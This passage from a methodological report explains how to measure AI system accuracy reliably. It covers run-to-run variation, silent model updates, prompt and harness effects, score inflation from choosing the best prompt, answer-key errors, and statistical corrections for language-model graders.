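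Hydari and Iqbal recommend using snapshots of the environment or recorded tool responses to repeat a run under the same conditions. This helps a tester find the source of variation. To estimate the accuracy users will get, however, the test must also include the slow databases, missing records and other disturbances they will face.

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University measured how consistently agents succeed. Their revised paper covers 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model made five attempts at each of 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer service tasks from τ-bench. Princeton's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes an early version of the study, which covered 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs.

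For each task, the researchers take the share p of the five runs that succeed and compute a consistency score of (2p − 1)². The score is 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if the split is four to one, and 0.04 if it is three to two. They then average the scores over the tasks. With only five runs, the score tends to be slightly too high, since a task with an even chance of success would average 0.2 instead of 0.

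Outcome consistency was low for all the models. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of solving a task. Overall reliability, which also covers robustness to disturbances and how well a model predicts its own failures, improved much less than accuracy over two years of releases. Reliability rose moderately on the customer service tasks and hardly at all on GAIA.

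The researchers set the temperature to zero to exclude random token choice, but they had to leave the reasoning models at their default settings, so the variation in those models may include random sampling. GAIA tasks also involve browsing the web, where pages can change between runs. The study therefore shows how inconsistent these agents were, but it cannot fully separate the causes. It also used only 26 customer service tasks, because the researchers left out the other 24 in the original set due to errors in the benchmark.

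The comment to NIST uses two hypothetical versions of the benefits system, both 93% accurate, to explain why consistency matters even when accuracy is the same. Version A always fails on the same 35 applications, while Version B has a 7% chance of failing on each application.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single run | 93% | 93% |
| Standard deviation between whole runs | 0 | 1.1 points |
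| Applications right on all five runs | 93% | about 70% |

Version A's errors may have something in common, such as handwritten forms, and the office could send those forms to a caseworker. Version B's errors have no pattern that would tell the office which forms to check. Running B several times and taking the majority answer would remove most of its errors, but this wouldn't help A, which repeats the same errors on every run. Real systems, such as Claude Opus 5 in Li and colleagues' business tasks, fall between these extremes.

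Testers can tell the two versions apart only if they keep the result of every run on every item, because a single run or a table of overall scores would show 93% for both.

### When a hosted model changes

A provider can replace the model behind an online service without changing its name. According to Joshi and colleagues, OpenAI warns customers that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs over time. OpenAI supplies a code called system_fingerprint to help customers track such changes. A tester who sees a new code knows that something in the service has changed, but not whether its accuracy has.

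Several companies may also host the same open model, and their results can differ. Yuan and colleagues ran identical models on 12 set-ups, and differences in hardware and batch size were enough to change the scores. Hosts can also choose different number formats and default settings. Fu and colleagues describe earlier research that compares outputs to detect whether a provider has swapped in a cheaper or less precise version of a model.

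Ordinary variation between runs makes such changes harder to spot. Joshi and colleagues cite work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy at temperature zero varied by double-digit percentages between repeated runs. A tester therefore needs to know how much the service's results normally vary before concluding that the service has changed.

One way to detect changes in the model is to submit a fixed set of items regularly, with many runs each. The provider will see these items, so retired test applications are suitable. Items on which the system is uncertain are especially useful, because a small change in the model can noticeably shift the mix of answers. For example, a system might answer "housing" on 133 of 200 runs of one application in June and on 100 of 200 in September. That drop from 66.5% to 50% is 3.4 times the standard error of the difference, and chance alone would produce a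 gap this large less than once in a thousand comparisons. Five runs on each date would be too few to distinguish the same shift from chance.

A tester who monitors 100 applications at the usual 5% significance level should expect a few apparent changes by chance, so a single unusual result is weak evidence of a real change. The tester should also compare results item by item, because an update can fix some errors and introduce others while overall accuracy stays at 93%.

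For an open model, the tester can run a reference copy and compare its answers with the host's. The tester should run the copy several times under different loads to measure how much its own answers vary. If the host's answers differ from the copy's by clearly more than that, the host is probably using a different version, number format or configuration.

If all five runs of the main test take place on a quiet night, the batches may be so similar that the results vary less than they would during office hours. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching had no effect on one model when the text was 512 tokens long, but altered more than half of its calculations at 384 tokens with smaller batches. Five identical answers in a quick check are therefore weak evidence that a system is deterministic. Spreading the runs over several days and times gives a more realistic measure of how much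 results vary, but it also gives the provider more time to update the model. Testers should record the date, host, model version and any fingerprint with every run, and repeat some monitoring items at the beginning and end. Otherwise, an update halfway through could leave them averaging the results of two different systems.

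## Accounting for prompt wording and test set-up

Repeated runs show how much the answers vary under the same prompt and set-up. Changing the prompt or the software around the model can raise or lower every run's score, and repetition alone would not reveal that effect.

Any change to the text a model reads can change its answer. In the benefits system, the instructions could ask for the applicant's "main need" or "most urgent need", which differ for some families. The prompt could label the categories with letters or numbers. Many prompts also contain a few worked examples, and moving the childcare example from first to last can change the answer even though the example itself stays the same.

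Other parts of the set-up process the model's input or output. The software might cut off applications after ten pages. A program might extract the answer by taking the first category name in the output. If the model writes "This is not a housing claim but a disability claim", the program records "housing", which lowers the score even though the model was right.

### How much of the sensitivity comes from marking

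Research in 2023 and 2024 reported that small changes to a prompt could alter scores considerably. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) cites a large study by Mizrahi and colleagues that found significant accuracy differences between wordings, and work by Voronov and colleagues in which no format was consistently best across models. It also reports that labelling the answer options with numbers instead of letters completely reversed the ranking of four open models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI-3.

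Hua and colleagues suspected that much of this came from rigid marking. They tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates each, and compared two ways of marking. The first used fixed rules. On multiple-choice tests, these rules compared the probabilities that the model gave to the answer options and counted the most probable one as its answer. If a model is about to write "The correct answer is B", it may give all the bare letters a low probability, and the template can influence which letter is most probable. In the second method, another language model judged whether the written answer meant the same as the correct one.

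Under rule-based marking, the accuracy of the open model Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points, compared with 0.5 points with the judge. Model rankings were also more stable with the judge. In the table, a rank correlation of 1 means that two templates put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The last column comes from a separate check in which people marked one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark.

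| Benchmark | Rank correlation, rules | Rank correlation, judge | Questions with the same mark under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (4 models) | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (4 models) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond (4 models) | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| MATH (7 models) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |

On MATH, the rule-based program could recognise equivalent expressions and did about as well as the judge, so good rules can also solve the problem. A judge can also add variation. The scores of Gemini 2.0 Flash on ARC-Challenge had a standard deviation of 2.0 points when the same model was the judge, but 0.5 points when GPT-4o-mini was.

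These results are good evidence that rigid marking exaggerated many of the earlier findings. But on the multiple-choice tests, the comparison changed both the marking method and the output being marked, because the judge marked a written answer while the rules used only probabilities. The templates were also tidy paraphrases, mostly written by GPT-4o, and real users may write vaguer or more unusual prompts.

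The last column shows that individual answers still changed. On GPQA Diamond, Gemma-2 got 24 of the 50 questions right under some templates and wrong under others. Average accuracy can stay almost the same because gains on some questions offset losses on others. Even if each answer had only an independent 2% chance of differing from the usual one, about 22% of questions would have at least one different answer across the twelve templates. Such changes matter less to an office interested in average accuracy than to an applicant whose category depends on the wording.

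*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) examines sensitivity in how models process the prompt. It compares 50 open models on multiple-choice questions, with five templates per question. It measures how much a small change in the template alters interactions, the joint effects that groups of words have on the output. The results broadly agree with how consistent the models' answers are, but the measure also detects changes that leave the answer the same and so don't affect accuracy.

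Whether a formatting failure should count as an error depends on how the output is used. If a caseworker reads it, "housing support" instead of "housing" does no harm, and marking it wrong understates the system's accuracy. If the office's software accepts only "housing", the application won't reach the right place, so the failure should count as an error. In that case, the test should use the same extraction program as the office.

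### The same model with two set-ups

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark places a model in unfamiliar games without explaining the rules or the goal. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on it, but scored 70.3% with the benchmark's standard set-up. The 100% score required a provider adapter, which is software that lets the model use its maker's own features for managing long tasks.

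The dispute over these features began with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8% in July with the official set-up. According to The Decoder, that set-up discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of keeping the reasoning between steps and turning on compaction, which summarises older text instead of cutting it off. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, replied that it left out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

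ARC Prize now reports scores for both set-ups. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in the standard set-up, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes, while the adapter also preserves reasoning that outsiders cannot see. The table combines Faisal's figures with those in ARC Prize's *Results*. *Results* does not label the set-up for Claude Fable 5.2's higher score, but the scores it lists for the other two models match their scores with the adapter.

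| Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 scores higher than GPT-6.2 Astra with the standard set-up but lower with the adapter. A claim that either model is "better at ARC-AGI-3" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the set-up.

The set-up can also change how much another setting matters. With the standard set-up, the earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. With the adapter, it scored 98.0% and 98.6%. The adapter therefore raised the score by 80 points at low effort but by 36 points at maximum effort. The widely quoted gap between 62.7% and 99.9% mixes effort levels, since the first score was at maximum effort and the second at high effort. A tester who varied only the effort or only the set-up would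 have missed how the two interact.

According to ARC Prize, the standard set-up is for comparing models through the same minimal interface, while the adapter is for measuring how well a model performs with the features its provider designed for it. A declared accuracy figure should come from testing the set-up that customers receive. If the benefits system keeps earlier correspondence with an applicant in memory, the test should do so too.

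### When to fix the prompt and when to sample it

If the provider writes the prompt and customers cannot change it, the prompt is part of the system, and testers should use exactly that prompt throughout. Testing other wordings would measure systems that nobody uses. If the provider later changes the prompt, it needs to recheck the accuracy figure.

If a later version of the benefits system lets each caseworker type instructions such as "What kind of help does this family need?", the accuracy figure has to cover the population of prompts that caseworkers write. Testers should draw a random sample of those prompts, ideally from logs of ordinary use, because their own paraphrases may be clearer or less varied than real prompts. Removing vague prompts from the sample would raise the score, just as removing difficult applications would.

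Many systems combine hidden instructions from the provider with a request from the user. Testers should keep the instructions fixed and sample the requests. The application itself is a test item, even though a member of the public wrote it.

*Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), makes a similar distinction. It recommends prompts and interaction styles close to those in real use. Marking should always be the same for every model, but how strictly to standardise the prompts depends on the purpose of the test. A prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what that model can do.

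### The variance when prompts differ

Suppose testers draw n items and k prompts, try every item with every prompt, and repeat each combination m times. If they draw the items and prompts at random and independently, the variance of the average score is

Var(score) = σ_I²/n + σ_P²/k + σ_IP²/(nk) + σ_R²/(nkm)

The four parts are:

- σ_I², the item variance, is how much the chance of a right answer differs between items, averaged over prompts.
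- σ_P², the prompt variance, is how much accuracy differs between prompts, averaged over items.
- σ_IP², the item-by-prompt variance, covers cases where a prompt helps with some items and hurts with others, like the answers that changed on GPQA Diamond.
- σ_R², the run variance, is how much the result varies when the same item and prompt are run again.

If the provider fixes a single prompt, the prompt term disappears. The item-by-prompt variance becomes part of the between-item variance for that prompt, so testers can use the simpler two-part calculation for items and runs.

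Suppose the standard deviation of accuracy across caseworkers' prompts is 2 points, and the testers use five prompts. The prompt term is 0.02²/5 = 0.00008, and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.9 points. Testing more applications cannot reduce this part of the error, because the testers would still have used only five prompts.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) counts prompt format and answer extraction, along with random token choice, as sources of "prediction noise". Its main formula divides prediction noise by the number of questions. For prompts, this works if every question gets its own independently drawn prompt. If the whole test uses one prompt, that prompt can shift the results on all the questions together, and the formula will understate the uncertainty.

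To see how the four parts combine, assume an average accuracy of 93%, an item variance of 0.030, a prompt variance of 0.0004, an item-by-prompt variance of 0.010 and a run variance of 0.0247. These values are invented, but they add up to 0.0651, the variance of a single right-or-wrong result at 93% accuracy.

| Design | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 500 items, the same 5 prompts for all, 1 run each | 2,500 | 1.24 points |
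| The same, with 10 runs each | 25,000 | 1.20 points |
| 5,000 items, the same 5 prompts for all, 1 run each | 25,000 | 0.93 points |
| 500 items, the same 50 prompts for all, 1 run each | 25,000 | 0.83 points |
| 500 items, 5 different prompts for each item, 1 run each | 2,500 | 0.86 points |

Repeating each combination ten times hardly improves precision. The last design, which uses 2,500 prompts once each, is nearly as precise as the best of the others with a tenth of the runs. If logs contain enough real prompts, testers who want only the average should use many prompts a few times each. With one run per prompt, though, they learn almost nothing about how well any particular prompt works.

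When a caseworker writes a new prompt for every application, testers can sample each prompt and its application together as one item, which preserves any connection between them. For example, caseworkers may write longer instructions for complicated cases, and pairing prompts with applications at random would lose this pattern.

The variance of the observed scores tends to overestimate the prompt variance because it also includes variation due to chance. With 500 items and one run each, the item-by-prompt and run variances in the example would give the scores a standard deviation of √((0.010 + 0.0247)/500), or 0.8 points, even if all prompts were equally good on average. If the true standard deviation between prompts is 2 points, the observed one will be about 2.2. Testers can subtract the variance due to chance, but an estimate based on only five prompts will still be very rough.

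### The average, the worst prompt and the range between them

Multi-prompt evaluation methods can produce several figures from the same data. The mean is the expected accuracy of a randomly chosen prompt, so it suits an office that wants to predict its total number of errors. But it may not match the accuracy that any one caseworker gets. If accuracy under different prompts follows a normal distribution with a mean of 93% and a standard deviation of 2 points, a declared accuracy of 92% would hold on average, but about 31% of prompts would fall below it.

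A quantile describes this spread. In the example, the 10th percentile is 90.4%, so nine out of ten prompts score at least that high. A quantile is useful to a buyer who will write one prompt and use it for years, because that buyer's accuracy is a single draw from the distribution.

The worst case is harder to interpret because it depends on how many prompts the testers tried. In the same example, the worst of five prompts averages 90.7% accuracy, and the worst of 50 averages 88.5%. A provider that tests fewer prompts will therefore tend to report a higher worst-case accuracy. Testers who report a minimum should always state how many prompts they tried and how they chose them. The minimum also tends to understate that prompt's true accuracy, because the lowest observed score usually belongs to a weak prompt that also scored low by chance.

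Measuring every prompt on every item is expensive. With 100 prompts and 500 items, there are 50,000 combinations. Hua and colleagues mention work by Polo and colleagues (2024) that estimates the distribution of accuracy across prompts more efficiently. One way to do this is to run only some of the combinations and use a statistical model to predict the rest. In a simple version,

log(p/(1 − p)) = a − b

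where p is the chance of a right answer, a is the quality of the prompt and b is the difficulty of the item. If testers run 2,500 combinations, each prompt meets 25 items and each item meets five prompts. A raw score based on 25 items has a standard error of about 5 points, but the model can take account of whether a prompt happened to meet hard items. It then predicts each prompt's accuracy on all 500, and the testers can calculate the mean and quantiles from these predictions.

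This simple model assumes that a better prompt is better for every item. If one prompt helps with disability applications and hurts with housing ones, the predictions can be wrong. Testers can check by holding back some completed runs and comparing them with the predictions, separately for each type of application. The predictions for individual prompts are also uncertain, so testers should be cautious about naming a best or worst one.

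### Choosing the best prompt without inflating the score

A provider with a fixed prompt usually tries several wordings before choosing one. If it reports the chosen wording's score on the same items it used to make the choice, that score overstates the system's accuracy. The same problem arises when a provider picks the best of several versions of a system.

Suppose the provider tries ten prompts, each with a true accuracy of 92%, on the same 500 items. Under the variances assumed above, the scores will differ by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. The best of ten will score about 93.3% on average, and the best of 100 about 94.1%. Because the prompts share the same items, an unusually easy set of applications would raise all the scores together, in addition to the bias from picking the best one.

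If some prompts are better than others, choosing among them improves the system. If the prompts' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points around a mean of 92%, the highest-scoring of ten prompts would have an observed accuracy of about 95.3% and a true accuracy of about 94.8%. The provider should keep that prompt, but its score on the test used to choose it is about half a point too high.

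Selection can also happen separately for each item. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe a set-up that first ran Claude Opus 4.8 on the public games. If it scored below 80 on a game, they ran Claude Fable 5 and kept the higher score. They state this rule openly, but it uses the test scores to decide which result counts. In the benefits test, this would mean rerunning only the wrongly sorted applications and counting any new right answers. If 40% of those reruns succeeded, accuracy would rise from 93% to 95.8%. The office could not reproduce this because it does not know which applications the system got wrong.

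The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of items and measure its accuracy on another. The chosen prompt may have scored well on the first set partly by luck, but that luck does not carry over to the second. The International Network's guidance calls tuning on the items used for the reported result one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work. As a starting point, it suggests using 2 to 5 items for early experiments, 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final result, with no overlap between the three sets. It also recommends recording the settings that testers tried and rejected.

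Those percentages would work badly for the benefits test. Reserving 25% of the 500 applications for the final measurement would mean testing on only 125, and with one run each, the standard error at 93% accuracy would rise from 1.1 to 2.3 points. According to the same guidance, the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more than its share. The provider should therefore draw a separate tuning set from the same pool of applications, use it to finalize the prompt, the extraction program and all the settings, and keep the full 500 for one final measurement.

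## Correcting for errors in the answer key and the grader

So far we have assumed that the main test's answer key and marking were perfect, so the 93% was the share of outputs that were right. In real tests, both often contain errors. If a caseworker misfiled a housing application under disability and the testers copied that category into the key, the system loses a mark for answering "housing" and gains one for repeating the caseworker's mistake.

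### How often answer keys are wrong

Northcutt and colleagues estimated in 2021 that an average of at least 3.3% of the labels in ten standard test sets were wrong, a figure cited in *Jais 3*. Recent audits of harder tests have found many more faults, although their figures need careful reading.

OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark it later abandoned. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required particular implementation details and so rejected many correct solutions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the task description never asked for. One description covered a single bug, while its tests covered three. OpenAI had chosen tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82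 faulty tasks mean that at least 16.4% of the 500 are faulty. If no legitimate solution could pass any of those 82, a perfect programmer would score at most 83.6%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions, has similar problems. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) approved only 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Eight models scored an average of 7 to 10 points higher on the verified version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer was wrong. Experts made the final decisions, but models helped find suspicious questions and propose repairs, so the new key may be slightly biased towards answers that models tend to give.

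Software can also search for errors. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), an automated check flagged 279 of 1,047 medical calculations (26.6%) as likely errors. Physicians agreed in all seven of their reviews, but a sample that small is compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 65%. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land (2026) used a statistical model of test results to find suspicious labels. Of the flagged items, 81% were wrong or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. Land also found that new benchmarks often copy labels, including errors, from older ones.

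The closest cases to the benefits system are tests of written rules. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) audited nine of them. In a tax test, the program that generated the answer key ignored an instruction to enter zero when a subtotal was negative. Fixing this changed 27 of the 300 answers in the key, and three models each gained 15 to 25 correct results from the same outputs.

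The marking program can cause larger errors than the answer key. In another tax test, it deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as 25,948,713. Fixing that fault and a smaller one raised the three models' scores from 8 or 9 accepted answers out of 96 to between 87 and 91. Marking can also be too generous. In an office task, an agent had to tell managers the cost of some equipment and whether the budget covered it. Xiao and Cai found that replies with the right cost but the wrong conclusion about the budget still received full marks.

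### The highest accuracy a faulty key can certify

Suppose the answer key is wrong for 5% of the benefit applications. A perfect system would score 95%. A system with a true accuracy of 92% would score about 87.4%, or slightly more if it sometimes made the same mistakes as the key. A provider that correctly claimed 92% would then seem to have overstated the system's accuracy.

An auditor who knows only that up to 5% of the key is wrong cannot tell which marks to change. The true accuracy on the test could therefore be up to 5 points above or below the observed 93%, anywhere from 88% to 98%. Even if the system scored 100%, the auditor could certify only that its true accuracy on the test was at least 95%. Adding applications with the same rate of key errors does not narrow this range.

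When an answer key gives identical inputs different labels, an auditor can calculate a limit on accuracy without knowing the right answers. Xiao and Cai found 60 groups of identical inputs with conflicting labels in the test portion of PolicyGuardBench, a benchmark for judging whether an agent's actions broke a policy. A system that always gives the same answer to the same input must disagree with at least 61 of the 11,545 labels, so it can score at most 99.5%. Most wrong labels have no conflicting label on an identical input, so the real limit may be lower.

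To correct the key, experts should recheck both the answers marked wrong and a random sample of those marked right. If they recheck only the answers marked wrong, their corrections can raise the score but not lower it, because errors that favour the system are among the answers marked right. *Jais 3* acknowledges this gap in its own audit of Arabic tests, which could not detect faults in questions that all the selected models answered correctly.

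### Language models as graders

A program can compare category names, but it cannot easily mark free text. Suppose a later version of the benefits system writes a short recommendation for each application. Testers could use a language model as the grader, giving it the application, the system's recommendation, and either the correct answer or a marking scheme, and asking it to reply "right" or "wrong". In another common format, the grader picks the better of two answers, which suits rankings but does not measure accuracy directly.

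Raw agreement with experts can make a grader look better than it is. If 91.4% of the recommendations are right, a grader that accepts everything agrees with the experts 91.4% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Here p_o is how often the grader and the experts agree, and p_e is how often they would agree by chance, given how often each marks an answer "right". The grader that accepts everything has a kappa of 0, and perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1.

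*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), the largest recent comparison, tested 21 models as graders on about 541,000 judgements. On MT-Bench, where experts choose between two chatbot answers, 85% agreement corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48. Part of the gap probably comes from ties, which the 85% figure excludes. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, kappa ranged from 0.27 for Mixtral 8x22B to 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. The choice of grader therefore matters a great deal, and a grader's good result on one kind of task is little evidence of how well it will do on another.

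A detailed marking scheme helps the grader. In *GradeLegal* (2026), GPT-5 graded German public-law exams using a sample solution and a marking scheme, and it agreed with experts (weighted kappa of up to 0.91) as closely as they agreed with each other. But *BenGER* (2026), also on German law, found that a grader good enough to replace a single expert on human-written answers failed the same test on answers written by language models. For the benefits system, experts should therefore check the grader on the system's own recommendations.

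Several biases can affect the marks:

- Some graders favour whichever answer comes first or second. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B's preference for one position was 19 points away from an even split, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's was only 0.2 points. This bias matters mainly when graders compare two answers.
- Older studies found a strong preference for long answers, but it was negligible in all 21 models.
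- A grader may favour its own outputs. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a grader may accept its own wrong answers simply because the question is hard, so researchers should compare this with how it treats wrong answers from an equally capable model. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, found no strong sign of graders favouring their own model family.
- The grader and the system may share misconceptions. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models in which the more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even across companies. Using another company's model as the grader is therefore only a partial safeguard.

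Graders also vary from run to run. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), four models repeated their marking ten times at temperature zero, and between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts changed, depending on the grader and the test. Most of these changes averaged out in the total scores, and the main grader put the same models at the top every time. Small differences between models are less reliable; in *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, the uncertainty from regrading was about as large as the typical gap between models ranked next to each other.

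Ayyagari recommends at least five repetitions. A reliable verdict on a single answer can take more. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that a majority vote needed 11 repetitions on average to match the result of 50 runs with 95% probability. But repetition cannot correct a systematic error. Qwen 3 8B, for example, was among the most consistent graders in Norman and colleagues' study as well as the most biased by position.

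### Correcting the score for the grader's errors

Two numbers describe how a grader's errors affect an accuracy figure. Let a be the share of right answers that it accepts and b the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If the true accuracy is θ, the expected observed accuracy p is

p = aθ + b(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p − b)/(a − b)

If the grader accepts 98% of right recommendations and 40% of wrong ones, and the observed accuracy is 93%, the true accuracy is (0.93 − 0.40)/(0.98 − 0.40) = 91.4%, which is below the declared 92%. At that accuracy, about 457 of 500 recommendations would be right and 43 wrong. The grader would accept about 448 of the right ones and 17 of the wrong ones, for a total of 465, or 93%.

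This grader agrees with the experts on 94.7% of recommendations, but its kappa is only 0.63. It inflates the score whenever the true accuracy is below 95.2%. Above that, wrong answers are so rare that the grader rejects more right answers than it accepts wrong ones, so the score is too low.

The formula goes back to work by Rogan and Gladen in 1978 on imperfect medical tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapted it to language models. Testers estimate a and b from outputs that both experts and the grader have marked, and the interval has to include the uncertainty in both. If the grader alone marks n outputs, and experts find m₁ right and m₀ wrong outputs in a separate sample, the variance is approximately

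Var(θ) = [p(1 − p)/n + θ²a(1 − a)/m₁ + (1 − θ)²b(1 − b)/m₀]/(a − b)²

Suppose n is 500 and the experts mark another 200 outputs, of which 183 are right and 17 wrong. The uncorrected 93% has a standard error of 1.1 points. Dividing by a − b raises this to 2.0 points even if the testers know a and b exactly. Including the uncertainty in a and b raises it to 3.1 points and gives a 95% interval of about 85% to 97%.

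Much of the added uncertainty comes from b, because it is estimated from only 17 wrong outputs. If b were really 30%, the true accuracy would be 92.6% and the declared figure would hold. If it were 50%, the true accuracy would be 89.6%. Lee and colleagues show how to divide the experts' work to reduce the uncertainty. Here the best sample would contain about one wrong output for every three right ones. This would lower the standard error only to 2.9 points, and testers would first have to find enough wrong outputs.

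The correction becomes unstable as a approaches b. With a = 0.98 and b = 0.90, it changes an observed accuracy of 93% to 37.5% and an observed 94% to 50%, so one point of chance variation moves the result by 12.5 points. If a equals b, the grader accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and its marks contain no information about accuracy.

Reusing a and b from another system is also risky. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers, with a − b of 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Using the same correction for both made Gemma appear 33 points worse, with an interval that excluded zero. The uncorrected scores also put Gemma behind, but by only 13 points. For the benefits system, this means estimating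 a and b again after any update that changes the kinds of mistakes the system makes.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) avoids estimating a and b separately. It measures the grader's average error on a random sample and subtracts it from the score:

1. The grader marks all the outputs.
2. A computer draws m of them at random, and experts mark these without seeing the grader's verdicts.
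3. For each output in the sample, the testers subtract the grader's mark from the experts' mark, counting "right" as 1 and "wrong" as 0. The difference is −1 if the grader accepted a wrong output, +1 if it rejected a right one, and 0 if they agree.
4. The testers add the average difference to the share that the grader accepted among the other n outputs.

As a formula, with Y for the experts' marks and Ŷ for the grader's,

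θ_PPI = p + (1/m) Σ(Y_j − Ŷ_j)

Suppose the grader accepts 93% of the outputs that only it has marked. Among 200 other outputs whose correct marks are known, it accepts 7 wrong ones and rejects 4 right ones. The true accuracy on those 200 therefore differs from the grader's acceptance rate by (4 − 7)/200 = −1.5 percentage points. Adding this difference to 93% gives an accuracy estimate of 91.5%.

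The two parts come from separate outputs, so their variances add up:

Var(θ_PPI) = p(1 − p)/n + s²/m

The variance of the differences, s², is 0.052 for this grader. If the testers ignored the grader and used only the experts' marks, the variance of their accuracy estimate would be θ(1 − θ)/m, or 0.079/m. PPI therefore saves expert work only if s² is smaller than θ(1 − θ) and n is large enough that the first term doesn't cancel the gain.

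A refinement called PPI++ controls how much the grader counts:

θ_PPI++ = Ȳ + λ(p − p_m)

Ȳ is the experts' accuracy figure for the sample, and p_m is the share of the same sample that the grader accepted. With λ = 0, only the experts count, and λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, show that the best value is

λ = n/(n + m) × θ(1 − θ)(a − b)/[p(1 − p)]

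If the grader is useless, a − b is zero, which makes λ zero, and PPI++ uses only the experts' marks. The table gives the standard errors for the example, with 200 expert-marked outputs in every row.

| Method | Grader marks 500 more outputs | Grader marks 5,000 more outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' marks alone | 2.0 points | 2.0 points |
| Correction with a and b | 3.1 points | 2.5 points |
| PPI | 2.0 points | 1.7 points |
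| PPI++ with the best λ | 1.7 points | 1.5 points |

In this example, correcting with a and b is worse than ignoring the grader. Lee and colleagues tested seven real graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough for this correction to beat using the same number of human labels directly. Chen and colleagues prove that, with large samples, PPI is always at least as precise as the correction with a and b.

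PPI++ cannot make up for a weak grader either. With very many outputs, the share of expert labels it saves equals the squared correlation between the grader's marks and the experts'. That share is 41% for the example grader, and it would be 79% for one that accepted 99% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Chen and colleagues tried the methods on Chatbot Arena data with 10% of the human votes, or 41 to 49 per comparison. PPI++ gave 90% intervals 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 76 to 96 points for the correction with a and b. But the simple formula gives about 23 to 26 points for the same number of human votes without the grader, so these graders saved few labels, if any.

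PPI needs a random sample from the test it corrects. If experts marked an older test on which the system was more accurate, the average difference would be wrong for the new one. Lee and colleagues point out that the correction with a and b still works if the grader's error rates on right answers and on wrong answers are the same in both tests. Fiedler's biology results show that this assumption can fail badly, so an auditor who can draw a fresh random sample from the new test should use PPI++.

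### How many outputs the experts need to mark

If true accuracy is near 91.4%, experts working alone need to mark about 760 outputs for a 95% margin of error of ±2 points, or about 340 for ±3 points. If the example grader marks another 5,000 outputs, PPI++ reduces these numbers to about 475 and 205. These figures assume that each output comes from a different application.

For a test of only 500 outputs, having experts mark them all is often simplest. This gives a standard error of about 1.3 points and needs no correction. A grader becomes useful when outputs are plentiful and expert time is scarce. Even then, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends validating automated marking against human judgements on a representative sample. A sample of 50 would contain only four or five wrong outputs, too few to show whether the grader recognises mistakes.

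### When experts disagree

These methods treat the experts' verdict as the truth, but experts often disagree. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), two experts comparing the same pair of research reports agreed only 58% of the time. The grader agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, but the interval was wide (54% to 80%) because there were only ten pairs of reports.

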